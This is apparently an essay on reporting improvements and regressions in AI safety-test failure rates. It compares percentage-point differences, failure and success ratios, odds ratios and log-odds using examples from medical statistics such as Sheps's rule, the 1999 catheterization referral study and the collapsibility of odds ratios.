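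There is also a theoretical argument for equal steps, at least for AI agents. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) assumes that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of one length succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about a tenth as long. If the length of task that agents can do doubles every seven months, reaching 99% on the longer tasks takes 3.3 doublings, or about two years, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about the same time.

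*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's revised conclusion that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. It also cites fitted curves in which the hazard accumulated by time t grows as t to the power κ, with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. On such a curve, each nine shortens the feasible task by a factor of about 10^(1/κ), or between 13 and 46. Recovering the original task length would take roughly two to three years at the same doubling rate. Each nine would still add the same delay, but a longer one than Ord first calculated. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that these fits can't distinguish a risk that falls during each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

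Experience with online services suggests the opposite. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running such services, says that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times more than the one before, because of the spare machines and engineers' time it requires. None of this evidence is about teaching a model to refuse attacks or avoid factual errors, so I don't think anyone should read equal steps on a log scale as equal amounts of safety work.

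The claim that each added nine brings the same benefit is even harder to defend. If every failure does the same harm, each nine brings a tenth of the benefit of the one before, because it prevents a tenth as many failures. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that if harm adds up in this way, the percentage-point difference may be all a decision-maker needs. A late nine can still be valuable at large scale. Kim and colleagues point out that in a million queries, a system that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times and one that is 99.999% reliable fails 10 times.

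On long tasks, a smaller gain in reliability can matter more than a larger one. Suppose an agent has to complete 1,000 independent steps and a single failure ruins the job. At 99% reliability per step, it almost never finishes. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 90% of the time. Improving reliability from 90% to 99% therefore makes practically no difference, while improving it from 99.9% to 99.99% helps the most.

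### When nearly everything fails

On a very hard test, the success ratio can change a lot while the failure ratio stays close to 1. If the failure rate falls from 95% to 90%, the failure ratio is 0.95 and the success ratio is 2.0, so the developer can say "5% fewer failures" or "succeeds twice as often". The difference is 5 points and the odds ratio is 0.474, the same as for the fall from 10% to 5% in the halving table, because the two cases are mirror images with failures and successes swapped.

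When both models fail most of the time, the failure ratio hardly changes. If both fail more than 90% of the time, the ratio must be between 0.90 and 1.11, so it barely shows early progress on a hard test. The earlier example with 1,000 attack attempts showed the same effect. Medical researchers have argued for decades over whether to count deaths or survivors, partly because the two ratios diverge in this way.

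### Two improvements that change places

Suppose a developer cuts a model's failure rate from 40% to 20% on one test and from 2% to 0.5% on another, and wants to say which test shows the larger improvement.

| Measure | 40% → 20% | 2% → 0.5% | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | −20 | −1.5 | First |
| Success ratio | 1.33 | 1.015 | First |
| Failure ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 | Second |
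| Hazard ratio | 0.44 | 0.25 | Second |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.246 | Second |

Both rankings are arithmetically correct. In 10,000 cases on each test, the first improvement prevents 2,000 failures and the second prevents 150. But the first removes only half of the existing failures, while the second removes three quarters.

Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, found the same reversal in deaths from COVID-19 as of June 2020. Among patients in their forties, 7.5% had died in Mexico and 0.9% in Italy. Among those in their sixties, 25.3% had died in Mexico and 10.6% in Italy. Mexico's death rate was 8.3 times Italy's for the younger group and only 2.4 times for the older group, but the difference between the countries rose from 6.6 to 14.7 percentage points. A health ministry that looked only at ratios might focus on patients in their forties,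 although lowering Mexico's death rate to Italy's would save more lives per patient among those in their sixties. The comparison doesn't account for other differences between the countries, such as how much they tested.

A quick check for this problem is to compare the failure ratio with the success ratio. Shannin and Brumback prove that if these two ratios rank two effects the same way, the percentage-point difference, the odds ratio and the hazard ratio all give that ranking too. For the odds ratio, this follows from the formula above. When they drew the four probabilities at random between 0% and 100%, the two ratios disagreed one time in six. Failure rates on safety tests aren't spread evenly over that range, so the rate of disagreement in real system cards could be quite different.

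If the two ratios rank the improvements differently, which one is larger depends on how often each kind of case comes up in use and how much harm a failure does. The developer can't settle that by choosing a different measure. A 20-point improvement on a test of mild rudeness may matter less than a 1.5-point improvement on a test of help with weapons.

### At exactly zero failures

| Measure | New model never fails (p1 = 0) | Old model never failed (p0 = 0), new one does |
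|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | −p0 | +p1 |
| Success ratio | 1 / (1 − p0), its maximum | 1 − p1 |
| Failure ratio | 0 | undefined |
| Hazard ratio | 0 | undefined |
| Odds ratio | 0 | undefined |
| Log-odds difference | minus infinity | undefined |

When the new failure rate is 0, the result is "100% fewer failures", whether the baseline was 40% or 0.1%. "Times fewer" is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. The log-odds difference is minus infinity, which makes any average that includes it unusable.

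The last column matters for regressions. If an older model never failed a test and the new one fails three times in 1,000, no failure ratio can express the deterioration, so the developer has to give the counts or the percentage-point difference. A ratio borrowed from another test won't help either, because multiplying it by a baseline of zero gives a predicted failure rate of zero. Huitfeldt and colleagues call this a zero-constraint.

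All this applies to true failure rates of zero. A test with no observed failures is consistent with a range of true rates, and the range depends on the number of cases tested. Kim and colleagues excluded pairs of models and maths problems that produced too few failures, because the true rates might be above zero but too low to detect on their budget.

### What stays readable near 100%

For one of their maths problems, Kim and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, taking the majority vote of 16 answers each time. Both models were therefore more than 99.9% accurate. With Qwen as the baseline, the failure ratio is 0.41, which is easy to explain as gpt-oss-20b failing 59% less often.

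The success ratio is 1.00036, which is accurate but useless because most readers would round it to "no difference". The difference of −0.036 percentage points is nearly as hard to read, but "360 fewer failures per million questions" is clear and also shows how rare the problem was. When failures are this rare, the odds ratio and the hazard ratio are both 0.41, the same as the failure ratio, so they add only a name that needs explaining. The log-odds difference of −0.88 is still usable for analysts who combine many tests, but there is no natural way to word it for other readers.

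Rounding can distort even the readable measures. To one decimal place, the two success rates are 99.9% and 100.0%, so gpt-oss-20b appears never to fail. To two decimal places, they are 99.94% and 99.97%, which give a failure ratio of 0.50 instead of 0.41. Developers who report success rates this high should also report the failure rates, to at least two significant digits.

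## Counting failures or counting successes

The failure ratio and the success ratio can rank two improvements in opposite orders, and medical researchers have argued over which to use since at least 1958. That year Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published "Shall we count the living or the dead?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Sheps wrote that if a treatment lowers mortality, doctors can report the absolute increase in survivors, the percentage increase in the living or the percentage decrease in the dead, and that the three often differ greatly. She described the problem, in a passage quoted by Colnet and colleagues, as "whether we shall count the failures or the successes".

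### Sheps's rule

Sheps thought the direction of the effect should decide whether to count failures or successes. Huitfeldt (2022) retells Sheps's argument in *Mindel C. Sheps* through her two examples, a polio vaccine and smoking.

A vaccine can only protect people who would otherwise have caught polio. If it never causes polio, the relative fall in cases is the share of those people whom it protects. The relative rise in people without polio has no such meaning, because most of them would have stayed healthy anyway. Conversely, smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so the relative fall in survivors is the share of those people whom it kills.

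Sheps says the right denominator is "the number of persons who could have been affected by the factor in question". She therefore recommends the failure ratio when an intervention lowers risk and the success ratio when it raises risk.

Half of this rule appeared in entomology decades earlier. In 1925, W. S. Abbott of the US Department of Agriculture proposed a formula for judging insect sprays that is equivalent to Sheps's measure for harmful interventions. Huitfeldt lists later rediscoveries in toxicology, psychology, philosophy and computer science, but thinks most clinicians and epidemiologists are still unaware of the idea.

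### Deriving the rule

Suppose a fix blocks a fixed share v of the failures that the older model would have made, and causes no new ones. The rest of the old failures remain:

p1 = (1 − v) × p0

Dividing by p0 gives a failure ratio of 1 − v. The baseline cancels, so the ratio is the same on an easy test and a hard one. The success ratio still depends on the baseline, as it did in the earlier table where every failure rate halved.

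Now suppose a change spoils a fixed share w of the cases that the older model handled correctly, and fixes nothing. The new failures come on top of the old ones:

p1 = p0 + w × (1 − p0)

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − p1 = (1 − w) × (1 − p0)

so the success ratio is 1 − w at every baseline, and the failure ratio is the one that moves. For a change that spoils 2% of good cases:

| Failure rate, old → new | Failure ratio | Percentage-point difference | Success ratio |
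|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2.98% | 2.98 | +1.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% → 11.8% | 1.18 | +1.8 | 0.98 |
| 40% → 41.2% | 1.03 | +1.2 | 0.98 |

The same damage looks like a tripling of failures on the easiest test and a 3% increase on the hardest.

### Carrying a ratio to another test

The choice matters most when someone measures an effect in one place and applies it in another. Doctors do this routinely. According to Huitfeldt, the Cochrane handbook and GRADE, a widely used set of guidelines for rating medical evidence, instruct clinicians to combine a patient's baseline risk with the relative risk from a trial.

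Suppose an update raises a model's failure rate from 1% to 3% on ordinary requests, and a customer wants to predict the failure rate on a harder set where the older model fails 40% of the time. The failure ratio is 3, and 3 × 40% is 120%, which is impossible. The success ratio is 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. Multiplying the old success rate of 60% by 0.98 gives 58.8%, so the predicted failure rate is about 41%. Adding the two-point increase to the old failure rate gives 42%. Multiplying the old odds of failure by the odds ratio gives a predicted failure rate of about 67%.

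Implausible predictions are harder to catch than impossible ones, as an example from Huitfeldt and colleagues shows. In an imagined trial, a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%, and the investigators want to predict the drug's effect in patients whose baseline risk is 10%. The failure ratio gives a predicted risk of 15%, and the success ratio gives 10.9%. In the trial, the drug harmed about 1 in 98 of the people who would otherwise have been fine. For 15% to be right, it would have to harm 5 in every 90 such people in the new group, more than five times the share, only because other people in that group were already at risk.

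### What has to be true of the causes

The derivation assumes that v or w stays fixed, which is a causal claim. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt et al., 2021), which reuses Sheps's title, gives causal models in which her preferred ratio stays the same between groups of patients.

Huitfeldt explains these models with "switches", hidden attributes that determine whether a person responds to a treatment. For an antibiotic, the switch could be a bacterial strain that the drug always kills. If that strain is equally common in two groups of patients, and no more common among high-risk people than low-risk people, the failure ratio will be the same in both groups. For a side effect, the switch could be a gene that causes an allergic reaction to the drug. If the gene meets the same two conditions, the success ratio will be the same in both groups.

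Counting failures and counting successes can lead to very different predictions. The 2021 paper uses an estimate that Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine multiplies the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, the failure ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while the success ratio predicts 1.0027%. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *Count the living or the dead?*, found it hard to believe that two summaries of one study could differ so much, and published an explanation by Martin Modrák. Modrák wrote that if the vaccine causes myocarditis only in people with some rare condition that otherwise rarely shows itself, then people prone to myocarditis for other reasons, such as a history of HIV, gain no extra risk from the vaccine, which would make the smaller figure the right one.

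Some switches reverse Sheps's rule. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine that some humans had kept our ancestors' ability to make vitamin C. Fresh fruit would prevent scurvy in everyone else, and the success ratio would describe its effect better than the failure ratio, even though fruit lowers the risk. Huitfeldt thinks such cases are rare in medicine and suggests an evolutionary reason. A gene that made people ill unless they took a modern drug would have harmed people for thousands of generations before the drug existed, so it would probably have died out.

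Software has no comparable safeguard. Suppose an older model had a bug that cut off 5% of its otherwise good answers, and the new version removes the bug. On a test where the new version fails 5% of the time, the old one failed 9.75% of the time. On a test where the new version fails 40% of the time, the old one failed 43% of the time. The failure ratio is 0.51 on the first test and 0.93 on the second, while the success ratio is 1.053 on both. A developer therefore needs to know whether a release added a protection or removed a defect before choosing a ratio to extrapolate with, because failures fall in either case.

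### Which measure generalizes

Colnet and colleagues ask how much a researcher has to know about a new population to predict a treatment's average effect there. They separate the traits that affect people's baseline risk from the traits that change how well the treatment works. In one of their simulations, six traits affected the outcome. Three of those also changed the treatment's effect, and four of the six were distributed differently in the new population. The two traits in both groups were enough to carry over the absolute difference, but carrying over any other measure required all four that were distributed differently.

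This is an advantage for the difference, but that simulation used an outcome without limits, such as a pain score. A failure rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so an effect in percentage points often depends on the baseline. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined trial of Russian roulette that counts deaths from any cause over 28 days. Every player has a 1 in 6 chance of being shot. Among healthy people, of whom 1% would have died anyway, roulette raises the death rate by 16.5 points, to 17.5%. Among very sick people, of whom 60% would have died anyway, the increase is only 6.7 points. The failure ratio is 17.5 in the healthy group and 1.11 in the sick group. The success ratio is 5/6 in both, which reflects that the gun is equally dangerous to everyone.

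For effects that only help or only harm, Colnet and colleagues recover Sheps's rule within each subgroup, but the rule doesn't fully hold after averaging across subgroups. The overall failure ratio is an average of the subgroup ratios, weighted by each subgroup's share of the baseline failures. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate in a category with a 40% baseline and cuts it by 90% in a category with a 2% baseline. If the two categories have equally many prompts, the overall failure ratio is 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the high-baseline category alone. If only a tenth of the prompts come from that category, the ratio is 0.38. The model is the same in both cases, so a developer who publishes an overall reduction should also report the share of prompts in each category.

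### Objections to a constant ratio

The weakest assumption is probably that the switches are unrelated to baseline risk. A reader of *shall we count the living or the dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that whatever puts a patient at extra risk of a side effect may well interact with the treatment too. The drug would then harm a larger share of high-risk patients than the success ratio predicts. The same could easily happen with AI models. For example, long conversations might be where the older model fails most and where an update does the most damage.

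Modrák calls the assumptions quite strong, though he agrees they may hold approximately in real cases. He doubts they hold for deaths from all causes, since a drug can prevent some deaths and cause others. Gelman has the more practical worry that an analyst may not know in advance whether a treatment raises or lowers risk, and may not be sure even after seeing the data. It seems strange to him to change models depending on the answer.

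Several readers of Gelman's post wanted to report the risks with and without treatment instead of choosing between counting failures and counting successes. Huitfeldt replied that patients should get those two probabilities, but that no trial is large enough to measure them for every kind of patient. Someone therefore has to extrapolate, which requires an effect measure.

That reply is weaker for an AI developer, who can usually test both models on the new category. It still applies to a customer who has a log of failures from the older model and a ratio from a press release. The customer's best option is to calculate a prediction from each ratio, and to run their own test if the two predictions would lead to different decisions.

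Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, reject any universal rule. They would prefer the percentage-point difference even for the polio vaccine if doses were scarce, because it shows where each dose prevents the most cases. This doesn't really conflict with Sheps, because a measure that carries over well to new groups may not be the most useful one for deciding whom to treat.

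### The dispute over health gaps

The same problem arises in research on health inequality, even though no treatment is being tested. Researchers compare two groups, such as rich and poor, and ask whether the gap between them has grown. As James Scanlan has long argued, the answer can depend on whether they count the bad outcome or the good one.

Suppose the failure rates in Scanlan's exam example were instead the shares of people who were unvaccinated, falling from 20% to 5% in a richer group and from 37% to 13% in a poorer one. An official who compared the two groups' unvaccinated rates could say that inequality had grown, while one who compared their vaccinated rates could say it had nearly disappeared. Shannin and Brumback report that Scanlan found such contradictions in data on vaccination and access to dialysis.

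In 2005 Kenneth Keppel and colleagues at the US National Center for Health Statistics recommended that researchers who compare relative gaps across several indicators express every indicator as an adverse event, for example by counting people who are unvaccinated. This stops anyone from picking the more convenient ratio, but it commits the agency to the ratio that tends to grow as health improves. The agency's 2015 guidelines instead treated a disparity as growing or shrinking if either ratio changed by a certain amount. Shannin and Brumback criticise this approach because the two ratios can move in opposite directions.

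An AI developer who always reports the failure ratio follows much the same convention as Keppel. This is a good habit, but readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether a larger relative reduction in failures came from a better model or an easier test.

Health economists tried to remove the asymmetry from the measure. Their standard tool, the concentration index, measures how unevenly health is spread between the poorest people and the richest. With a yes-or-no outcome, the index's maximum depends on how common the outcome is, and counting the sick instead of the healthy changes its size. Adam Wagstaff proposed dividing the index by its maximum in 2005. Guido Erreygers proposed a different correction in 2009, and the two debated the corrections in print. Both corrected indices have the same size whichever outcome researchers count.

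They can still disagree with each other. Take two groups of equal size with failure rates a and b, where b is the higher rate, m is the average of the two, and income makes no difference within a group. The indices then reduce to

- Erreygers: b − a
- Wagstaff: (b − a) / (4 × m × (1 − m))

Erreygers's index is the percentage-point difference, and Wagstaff's is roughly a quarter of the log-odds difference. For the vaccination figures, Erreygers's index falls from 0.17 to 0.08, while Wagstaff's rises from 0.21 to 0.24. Each index gives a gap of the same size whether one counts survivals or deaths, but because the two move in opposite directions here, they don't settle whether the gap grew.

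### When the measures must agree

The measures often lead to the same conclusion. They always show the same direction of change, because a fall in the failure rate gives a failure ratio below 1, a success ratio above 1 and a negative difference. They can differ only on which of two changes is larger, and Shannin and Brumback's theorem rules that out whenever the failure ratio and the success ratio give the same ranking. The theorem holds for any rates between 0% and 100%, and also covers a hazard ratio that counts successes instead of failures.

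The case of the difference takes only a few lines to prove. Write y for the relative cut in failures and x for the relative gain in successes:

y = (p0 − p1) / p0

x = (p0 − p1) / (1 − p0)

Turning both fractions upside down and adding them gives

1/x + 1/y = (1 − p0 + p0) / (p0 − p1) = 1 / (p0 − p1)

If x and y are both larger in one group, the left side, 1/x + 1/y, is smaller there, so the difference p0 − p1 must be larger. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, x is 0.037 and y is 0.944, so 1/x + 1/y is 27.0 + 1.06, or about 28. This matches the number needed to treat calculated earlier.

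Agreement between the relative reduction and the difference in risk can be fragile. Shannin and Brumback give an example from the trial of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Among people at risk of severe disease, 4 of 3,206 vaccinated people and 43 of 3,167 people on placebo fell ill. Among everyone else, the figures were 7 of 10,928 and 142 of 10,906. The vaccine cut the risk of illness by 90.8%, or 1.23 percentage points, in the at-risk group and by 95.1%, or 1.24 points, in the other group. Both reductions were larger in the lower-risk group, but with one more case among the vaccinated people in that group, the percentage-point reduction would have been larger in the at-risk group.

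### Better in some categories, worse in others

New models often improve in some categories of a safety test and regress in others. None of the medical papers discusses AI models, so the advice that follows is an inference from their results.

The same categories count as improved under any measure, and their improvements rank in the same order wherever the two ratios agree. Sheps's rule gives a reasonable first guess for an untested category if the release only fixed failures or only caused new ones.

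Most releases probably do both. If a release fixes a share v of the old failures and spoils a share w of the old successes, then

p1 = (1 − v) × p0 + w × (1 − p0)

Huitfeldt and colleagues give an example in which v is 95% and w is 1%, with baselines of 0.5% and 5%. Two more baselines make the pattern clearer:

| Failure rate, old → new | Failure ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5% → 1.02% | 2.0 |
| 1.04% → 1.04% | 1.0 |
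| 5% → 1.2% | 0.24 |
| 20% → 1.8% | 0.09 |

The same release doubles failures in the easiest category and cuts them by 91% in the hardest. A developer might look for a separate cause of the regression, although the release did the same thing in every category. No single ratio can describe its effect across categories. A customer who applied the 91% cut to a category with a 0.5% baseline would expect a failure rate of 0.045%, but the actual rate would be more than twenty times as high.

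AI developers can measure v and w directly by running both models on the same prompts and counting how many old failures the new model fixed and how many old successes it turned into failures. Doctors can't do this, because a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. Since models answer with some randomness, a few results will switch by chance, and developers can see how many by running the older model twice.

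However, Sheps's rule is a poor guide to wording a claim. Suppose one category improves from 2% failures to 1%, and another of equal size regresses from 1% to 2%. A developer following the rule would report "50% fewer failures" in the first and "1% fewer successes" in the second, although the total number of failures hasn't changed. One reader of Gelman's post raised this problem for medicine, where putting benefits and harms on different scales makes them harder for patients to weigh against each other. A developer who reports improvements as failure ratios should report regressions the same way, which here means reporting "twice as many failures" in the second category.

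## When odds ratios and log-odds help and when they mislead

An odds ratio can be calculated from either failures or successes, because swapping the two only inverts the ratio. An odds ratio of 0.25 for failure is the same result as an odds ratio of 4 for success. Statisticians also use odds ratios in studies and models where other ratios work badly or not at all. But many people mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, and in 1999 that mistake led to meetings at the White House.

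### Doctors' referrals for chest pain

In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) tested whether doctors treat patients with chest pain differently depending on race and sex. Each of 720 doctors watched a video interview with one patient, played by an actor, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, a test in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart. The actors wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. The doctors referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of black patients. They also referred 90.6% of men and 84.7% of women.

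The paper's abstract gave an odds ratio of 0.60 for each comparison and left out the referral rates. Newspapers reported this as "40% less likely". A trade article, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), reported that women received 60% of the referrals that men did, and that black women received 40% of the referrals of white men. At that rate, doctors would have referred about 36% of the black women, but they referred about 79%.

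The steps from the two rates to the published number are:

- odds of referral for white patients: 0.906 / 0.094 = 9.64
- odds of referral for black patients: 0.847 / 0.153 = 5.54
- odds ratio: 5.54 / 9.64 = 0.57, which rounds to 0.6
- ratio of referral rates: 0.847 / 0.906 = 0.93

The doctors were therefore 7% less likely to refer a black patient, not 40%. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published this correction in the same journal in July 1999. They also pointed out that the whole gap came from black women. The odds ratios relative to white men were 1.0 for black men, 1.0 for white women and 0.4 for black women, whose referral rate was 13% lower. The statistical test for this pattern fell just short of the usual threshold. Three other doctors put the result more simply in a letter. Out of ten patients in each group, the doctors would refer nine white men, nine black men,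 nine white women and eight black women.

By then, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, there had been talk of congressional hearings and federal legislation. Schulman and colleagues conceded the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the media's overinterpretation. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists said the difference in care mattered however anyone reported it.

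He had a point, because "7% less likely" can also give the wrong impression. The doctors did not refer 15.3% of black patients and 9.4% of white patients, so black patients were 63% more likely to go without a referral. Black women were more than twice as likely as white men to go without one. Every patient in the study had an abnormal stress test, so a missed referral may well be the outcome to worry about.

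White patients were 39% less likely to go without a referral (9.4 / 15.3 = 0.61). Newspapers reported almost exactly this number but wrongly applied it to getting a referral. An odds ratio is always closer to the ratio of probabilities for the rarer outcome. Here that outcome was going without a referral, and on most safety tests it is failure.

### The argument in the medical journals

David Sackett, Jon Deeks and Douglas Altman attacked the odds ratio in a short 1996 article, "Down with odds ratios!" Huw Davies, Iain Crombie and Manouche Tavakoli took a milder view in *When can odds ratios mislead?* (BMJ, 1998). They agreed that reading an odds ratio as a ratio of risks exaggerates the effect, but thought the error was serious only when the effect was large and the initial risk was high.

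Replying under the same title, Deeks (1998) objected that they had not thought enough about treatments that make a common event less common. In a trial of a programme to encourage breastfeeding, 91% of mothers in the control group had stopped breastfeeding by three months, compared with 63% of those in the programme. The proportion who stopped was 31% lower in the programme group, but the odds of stopping were 84% lower. Deeks said that medical trials often study events this common.

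An odds ratio can mislead when the baseline rate is high, even if the effect is modest. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* includes a study of whether testing patients on the spot reduces antibiotic use. Without the test, 78% of patients took antibiotics. The risk ratio was 0.82 and the odds ratio was 0.50, so a reader who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would report a 50% reduction instead of 18%.

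Researchers misread odds ratios as risk ratios fairly often. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review that found this mistake in 26% of 151 obstetrics and gynaecology studies, and a later review of obesity research that found it in 23%. There is less opportunity for the mistake in clinical trials. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome in five leading medical journals. Only 24 reported an odds ratio for that outcome, but in five of those the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

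Some statisticians disagree with the critics and prefer the odds ratio to the relative risk. In a reply on the BMJ's website, one of them called the odds ratio the "gold standard" and said the relative risk is acceptable only when events are rare, because it then approximates the odds ratio. The argument was based on symmetry, meaning that the measure of an effect shouldn't depend on the arbitrary choice to count deaths or survivors. The statistician compared using a risk ratio to testing for an association with only two of the four cells in a table.

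The odds ratio's symmetry is useful for AI developers, who mix success rates and error rates, but it doesn't help a reader who can't interpret an odds ratio. The choice between counting successes and counting failures also isn't always arbitrary, since Sheps's rule bases it on the direction of the effect.

### Studies that start from the outcome

In a case-control study, researchers choose a group of people who have a disease and a group who don't, then count how many in each were exposed to a suspected cause. Because the researchers decide how many sick people to include, the share of sick people in the study doesn't show how common the disease is. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) explain in *Authors' Reply* that the odds ratio is therefore the only possible estimate.

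In their example, 20% of a population has a trait, and the risk of disease is 2.5% with the trait and 1% without it. Among 10,000 people, 50 with the trait and 80 without it would fall ill. Suppose a study includes all 130 of these people and 130 healthy ones, of whom about 26 have the trait and 104 don't. Dividing the number of sick participants by the total gives apparent risks of 66% with the trait and 43% without it, and an incorrect risk ratio of 1.5. The odds ratio is (50 / 80) / (26 / 104) = 2.5, which matches the true risk ratio because the disease is rare.

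An AI developer would have the same problem if it took 130 failed conversations from an incident log and 130 good ones, then looked up which model had handled each. The developer can avoid this by drawing the comparison group from all conversations instead of only the good ones. The same calculation then estimates the failure ratio itself, however common failures are. In the disease example, the comparison group would be everyone, 2,000 people with the trait and 8,000 without, and (50 / 80) / (2,000 / 8,000) is exactly 2.5.

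In an ordinary safety test, the developer picks the prompts and then counts the failures, as in a clinical trial. Both failure rates are known, so the developer can calculate any ratio directly. One reader, responding to Davies and colleagues on the BMJ's website, argued that trials therefore don't need the odds ratio at all.

### Why regression models use log-odds

That reader's argument is weaker when researchers want to separate the effects of several factors. The usual tool is logistic regression, which adds the effects together on the log-odds scale. A developer with easy and hard prompts might obtain this equation for the failure rate:

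ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.94 − 1.39 × new + 4.33 × hard

Here "new" is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, and "hard" is 1 for hard prompts and 0 for easy ones. The old model's log-odds of failure are −2.94 on easy prompts, or a 5% failure rate, and −2.94 + 4.33 = 1.39 on hard prompts, or 80%. The new model fails on 1.3% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones.

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum of terms converts to a probability between 0% and 100%. Adding effects in percentage points can give impossible results, such as the −10% failure rate predicted earlier. In the equation, the effect of the new model is −1.39 at both levels of difficulty, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^−1.39 ≈ 0.25.

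Schulman and colleagues reported odds ratios because they had used logistic regression to account for the patients' age, symptoms and test results. But they had shown every combination of these characteristics equally often, and the odds ratio was 0.6 with or without the adjustment, so they could have led with the plain referral rates.

Grant, in *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks*, calls odds ratios a "necessary evil" and advises authors and readers to convert them. In the terms of a safety test, the conversion is

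failure ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 0.6 means 40% fewer failures when the baseline failure rate is 1%, 25% fewer when it is 50%, and 6% fewer when it is 90%. Someone who doesn't know the baseline can calculate the reduction for several plausible values and report the range.

### Whether one odds ratio fits every baseline

In 2020 the epidemiologist Suhail Doi and colleagues reopened the dispute by proposing that medical researchers replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They argued that the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common, so its size reflects the baseline risk as well as the treatment. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which is about combining odds ratios from many trials, summarizes their main argument, that the same odds ratio can hold in groups with very different baseline risks but the same risk ratio can't, because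 a risk can't exceed 100%.

That limit matters only for ratios above 1, so the argument has little force for safety improvements, where the failure ratio is below 1.

It also shows only that an odds ratio could stay constant. Replying to Doi, Xiao and colleagues looked at thousands of meta-analyses in the Cochrane database and found that odds ratios also tended to vary with the baseline risk. In the imagined Russian roulette trial described earlier, the odds ratio for death is 21 among healthy players and 1.3 among very sick ones. Colnet and colleagues show that each of the usual measures captures the treatment's effect under some process for generating the outcomes.

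### An overall odds ratio that fits no group

Suppose that half the prompts on the developer's test are hard and half are easy.

| Prompts | Old model | New model | Odds ratio | Failure ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.625 | −30 |
| Easy half | 5% | 1.3% | 0.25 | 0.26 | −3.7 |
| Whole test | 42.5% | 25.6% | 0.47 | 0.60 | −16.9 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 on the hard prompts and 0.25 on the easy prompts, but 0.47 on the whole test. The arithmetic is correct, and both models answered the same prompts.

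Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is always a weighted average of its values in the groups. The percentage-point difference is collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the prompts. The failure ratio is also collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the old model's failures. The hard half accounted for 94% of those failures, so the overall ratio is 0.94 × 0.625 + 0.06 × 0.26 = 0.60. The odds ratio is not collapsible. It is 0.25 in each half but 0.47 overall, and no weighted average of 0.25 and 0.25 can equal 0.47. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) gives general weights for the difference and the risk ratio and shows that none exist for the odds ratio.

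This happens because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. If every prompt had started with a failure rate of 42.5%, an odds ratio of 0.25 would have reduced it to 15.6%. But the easy prompts started on the flat part of the curve, where the same change in log-odds lowered their failure rate by only 3.7 percentage points. The average failure rate therefore fell only from 42.5% to 25.6%, an odds ratio of 0.47.

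The discrepancy is often smaller than this. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example in which the odds ratio is 5 in each of two groups and 4.1 overall. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) states that a large discrepancy requires both a strong effect and very different risks in the groups. Safety tests can easily meet both conditions, because a new model can be far safer than the old one and the tests often mix attacks that almost never work with attacks that usually do.

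The odds ratio therefore depends on what else is in the regression. A developer gets 0.25 if the regression includes prompt difficulty and 0.47 if it doesn't. Neither is wrong, because 0.25 describes prompts of a given difficulty and 0.47 describes the test as a whole. *Rothman diagrams* points out that teachers often tell students to look for confounding by checking whether an estimate changes after adjustment. An odds ratio can change after adjustment even when there is no confounding.

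Odds ratios can also mislead when compared between tests. If a second test contained only hard prompts, its odds ratio would be 0.25, and an analyst comparing this with the 0.47 would probably conclude that the new model's advantage was greater on the second test. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes the same problem in medical reviews, where researchers usually assume that every trial estimates the same odds ratio even though the trials enrolled different mixes of patients.

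The hazard ratio isn't collapsible either, which is why the Gray Swan comparison per attempt required scenarios of about equal difficulty.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The best case for log-odds in AI evaluation comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests. Item response models estimate how able each test taker is and how difficult each question (or "item") is, and put both on one scale. In the simplest version,

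log-odds of success = θ − b

where θ is the ability of the model and b is the difficulty of the item. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

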